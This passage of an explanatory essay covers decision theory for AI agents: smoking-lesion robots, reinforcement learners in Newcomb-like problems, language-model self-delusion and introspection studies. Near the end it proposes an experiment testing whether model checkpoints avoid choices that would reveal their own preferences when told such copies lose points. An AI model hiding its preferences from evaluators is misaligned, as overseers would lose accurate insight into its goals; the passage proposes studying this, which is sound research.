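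Song and colleagues also studied sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. An earlier study had found that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. But Song and colleagues showed that the answers followed the style of the sentence rather than the setting, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models, and concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

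The temperature experiment comes closest to the robots' position, because the model inferred a hidden fact about itself from its own output. But it reasoned badly, because the instruction called for a crazy sentence, so writing one was little evidence of a high temperature. The robots do better, since they allow for exploration and raise their estimate of being smoke-lovers only to 60 percent. Temperature isn't a goal, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model infers its values from what it does.

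### Outcomes that depend on what an agent is like

The hunter responds only to what a robot wants, not to what it does. Real environments often respond to an agent's general way of behaving. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving would probably look better, because having fewer accidents would outweigh the longer journeys. But if a company sells many cars that are known to be careful, other drivers may cut in front of them and refuse them right of way. The paper cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars.

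Recommendation systems are another of their examples. Someone who wants to watch a cat video may avoid it because she knows the system will then recommend cat videos for weeks. Her response to today's recommendation depends on the system's policy, its rule for choosing what to recommend in each situation.

These examples differ importantly from the smoking robots. Other drivers would eventually treat the company's cars differently if it gave them a bolder policy, whereas the hunter would come for a smoke-lover under any policy. A closer parallel would be two makes of car that differ in how much they value speed. Other drivers can tell the makes apart by their badges, and they cut in front of every car of the timid make, however it drives that day. If a car can't read its own badge, it might avoid driving timidly because that would be a sign that it was of the timid make. The only far-fetched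 part is that the car can't find out its make, since the manufacturer could tell it.

### Learning the value of an act from experience

Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning agents that estimate, for each act, the reward they can expect if they take it, and increasingly take the act with the highest estimate. An agent bases each estimate on the rewards it received when it took that act. The estimate is therefore a conditional expectation, which EDT also uses, and the agent needs no causal map to form it.

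Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent ends up following EDT if it responds to a Newcomb-like problem by doing whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. For example, if a predictor foresees the act itself, the agent earns more when it leaves the visible money, so it learns to leave it. Simple learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) likewise learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

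The result changes if the predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee which act the policy will produce on a given occasion. Bell and colleagues think this is more realistic for AI systems, which can choose at random with probabilities that someone could work out from their source code. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with the same probability p that the agent leaves the visible 5. Leaving the 5 is then worth 10p on average, and taking it as well as the box is worth 10p + 5.

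| Probability of leaving the visible money | Value of leaving it | Value of taking both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always leaving the visible money is the best policy and earns 10. But if an agent with this policy occasionally explores by taking both boxes, it gets 15 each time. It raises its estimate for taking both and does so more often, and as a result it finds the closed box full less often. Taking both still looks better by 5 at every stage, so the agent ends up taking both and earning 5.

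Their main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the agent's probability of taking an act whose estimate is close to the highest approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If the policy does settle down, every act the agent still takes must be among the best given that policy, which is the ratifiability condition. Common learning methods satisfy the accuracy assumption if the agent keeps exploring every act, the learning rates are suitable and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

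This result requires the agent to keep exploring. An agent that stopped could go on leaving the visible money forever, because it would never discover that taking both paid 15. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for such agents, which says that all the acts they keep taking must be equally good, but untried acts might be better. So in this problem, exploration makes the agent's estimates more accurate but lowers its earnings.

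It also makes an apparently evidential method behave causally, because a fixed policy screens off the act from any prediction based on the policy, much as in Demski's proof about agents that know their own decision. However, an agent can get only poor estimates for acts it rarely takes. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how such estimates can keep an agent built around a logical inductor from ever trying an option.

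Some agents never settle on a policy. An agent that always favors the act with the highest estimated value can't adopt the even mixture that Death in Damascus requires, so its estimates of which city is better keep changing. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the policy, but they construct a problem with three acts where a more gradual learning method almost surely fails to converge to it.

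### Whose experience the robots learn from

Bell and colleagues don't discuss the smoking robots, but we can apply the same kind of learning to them. The hunter doesn't respond to a robot's policy, so this case is simpler than one with a predictor. What a smoke-lover learns depends on whose experience it uses. Assume the robots train in a simulation with equal numbers of the two types, where a robot that the hunter catches loses 100 and starts again.

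| What the smoke-lover learns from | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own rewards | −90 | −100 | It smokes |
| The rewards of all robots, which share one policy | −45.5 | −50 | All robots smoke |
| All robots' records of the hunter, combined with its own utilities | −50 | About −50 | It hardly ever smokes |

A smoke-lover that learns from its own rewards makes no mistake, since its training works like Carlsmith's practice rounds. It doesn't need a belief about its type, because its rewards already reflect it.

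If all the robots pool their rewards and share one policy, both types explore equally often, and the values match those from Treutlein's repaired formula.

Demski's result appears only in the last row. There the robots pool their information about who survives, but each evaluates outcomes with its own utilities, so they settle into his equilibrium. Simple reinforcement learners therefore don't resemble the robots much. A system with a shared model of the world and individually trained goals would resemble them more. An engineer might build one to save effort, training a single model on everyone's data and then adjusting copies for different purposes. Whether the copies would know their own goals depends on how much self-knowledge the adjustment gave them. Plunkett and colleagues measured how much self-knowledge this kind of adjustment gives.

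The source of the reward matters too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's act. The agent's behavior then depends on both the decision theory it uses to maximize its score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Suppose an overseer knows that a robot loves smoking but estimates its chance of survival only from whether it smokes. If 70 percent of smokers and 50 percent of abstainers in his records met the hunter, he would score smoking at −60 and abstaining at −50. A robot that learned perfectly from these scores would abstain because of the overseer's mistake.

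Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, build on the theorem of Bell and colleagues. Their agent evaluates whole policies instead of single acts. Where it can't assign probabilities to the possible environments, it judges each policy by its worst case. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible money is worth 1 and a full closed box is worth 10. A predictor with accuracy α predicts that the agent will leave the visible money with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the probability that it does so. The expected reward of the policy is then:

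10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This increases with p if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, so leaving the money is best when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of this threshold. An agent that estimated the value of each act under a fixed policy would take both boxes whatever the value of α.

Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn about the problem. The result shows that evaluating policies works when the agent already knows how its environment depends on its policy. A smoke-lover would smoke, as it does under CDT, if it were told just as clearly that the hunter's list didn't depend on its policy. An agent that had to learn about this relationship from other robots' records would find that policies of smoking were correlated with destruction, and could make the mistake that Demski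 attributed to updateless EDT.

### Models that learn from their own output

Training a language model first to predict text leads to a different problem. A model that predicts well must infer hidden facts about the writer from what the writer has already written. When the model produces text itself, it may make the same inferences from its own words. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors self-delusions.

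In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's behavior, without being given the prize's location beforehand, learns that each box is equally likely to be opened and that opening a box always reveals the prize. To imitate the expert, the model picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having picked the right box. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it assigns the correct probability, one half.

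Ortega and colleagues also tested this over twenty rounds with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that doesn't know which machine is best starts by giving each a probability of 20 percent. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. By Bayes' rule, it should then reach one of these estimates that machine 3 is the best:

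If it treats its pick as evidence: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

If it treats its pick as an intervention: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 8%

A model that treats its picks as evidence thus becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues published for such a model, it settled mostly on a wrong machine. A model that treated its picks as interventions was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs.

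Like the robots, these models treat their own acts as evidence, but they make a different mistake. The expert's choice is good evidence about the prize because it is based on the expert's knowledge. The model's choice is not, so the model is wrong to treat it as such evidence. A smoking robot is right about what its act reveals, and its only mistake is to abstain because of it.

An agent that plans by conditioning on success reasons more like the smoking robots. Some systems learn to predict acts from records that include the final result. To make such a system perform well, its user asks it to continue a record marked with a good result. Ortega and colleagues warn that this also leads to delusions, because choosing the result is itself an act and gives the model no real information about hidden facts.

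Suppose a smoke-lover learns from the records of robots that follow CDT, each labeled with the robot's final utility. Smoke-lovers in these records mostly smoke and get −90, and non-smoke-lovers mostly abstain and get 0. The best recorded result is 0, and every robot that got it abstained. If the smoke-lover predicts what a robot with this result would do and does the same, it will abstain and get −100. That is 10 less than it would get by smoking, the same loss that Demski's EDT robots suffer.

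In the original smoking lesion case, frequencies observed among ordinary smokers need not apply to an agent who chooses differently. A model trained to continue records applies such frequencies anyway, even if nobody programmed it to follow EDT. If its records stated each robot's type, the model could look up what smoke-lovers did, and the problem would disappear.

Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little in real language models when the model can infer the hidden facts from the conversation, and to matter more when the conversation is ambiguous. Their remedy is to let the model choose its own actions during training and then show it what an expert would have done in the same position. This requires an expert who is available throughout training. They considered it an open problem to get the same result from a fixed set of demonstrations, because these don't show what the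 expert would have done after the model's mistakes.

### Answers to decision problems

Asking language models about decision problems is a more direct way to find out whether they reason evidentially. In 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models tended to express attitudes more favorable to EDT. Those models are now old, and a model's attitude towards Newcomb's problem is weak evidence of how it would choose in the robots' position, because questions about that problem normally include what the agent wants. If told that an agent loved smoking, a model that favored EDT could apply the tickle defense and recommend smoking.

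A model's stated view may also differ from how it chooses. In the early checkpoint that Atkinson and colleagues tested, the model's reported preferences did not match its choices. Their two checkpoints would be a good starting point for an experiment on the robots' mistake, because both choose well but only the later one can report its preferences accurately. Experimenters could train copies of each checkpoint to have one of two preferences. They could then tell each copy that all copies with a particular one of these preferences will lose points whatever they choose, and offer it a choice that would reveal its own preference.

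If the early checkpoint avoided the revealing choice and the later one didn't, the early checkpoint's lack of self-knowledge would be a likely explanation. If both avoided it, they might have misread the rules and thought that the choice caused the loss. If neither avoided it, the early checkpoint would not have made the robots' mistake, even though it lacked self-knowledge as they do.
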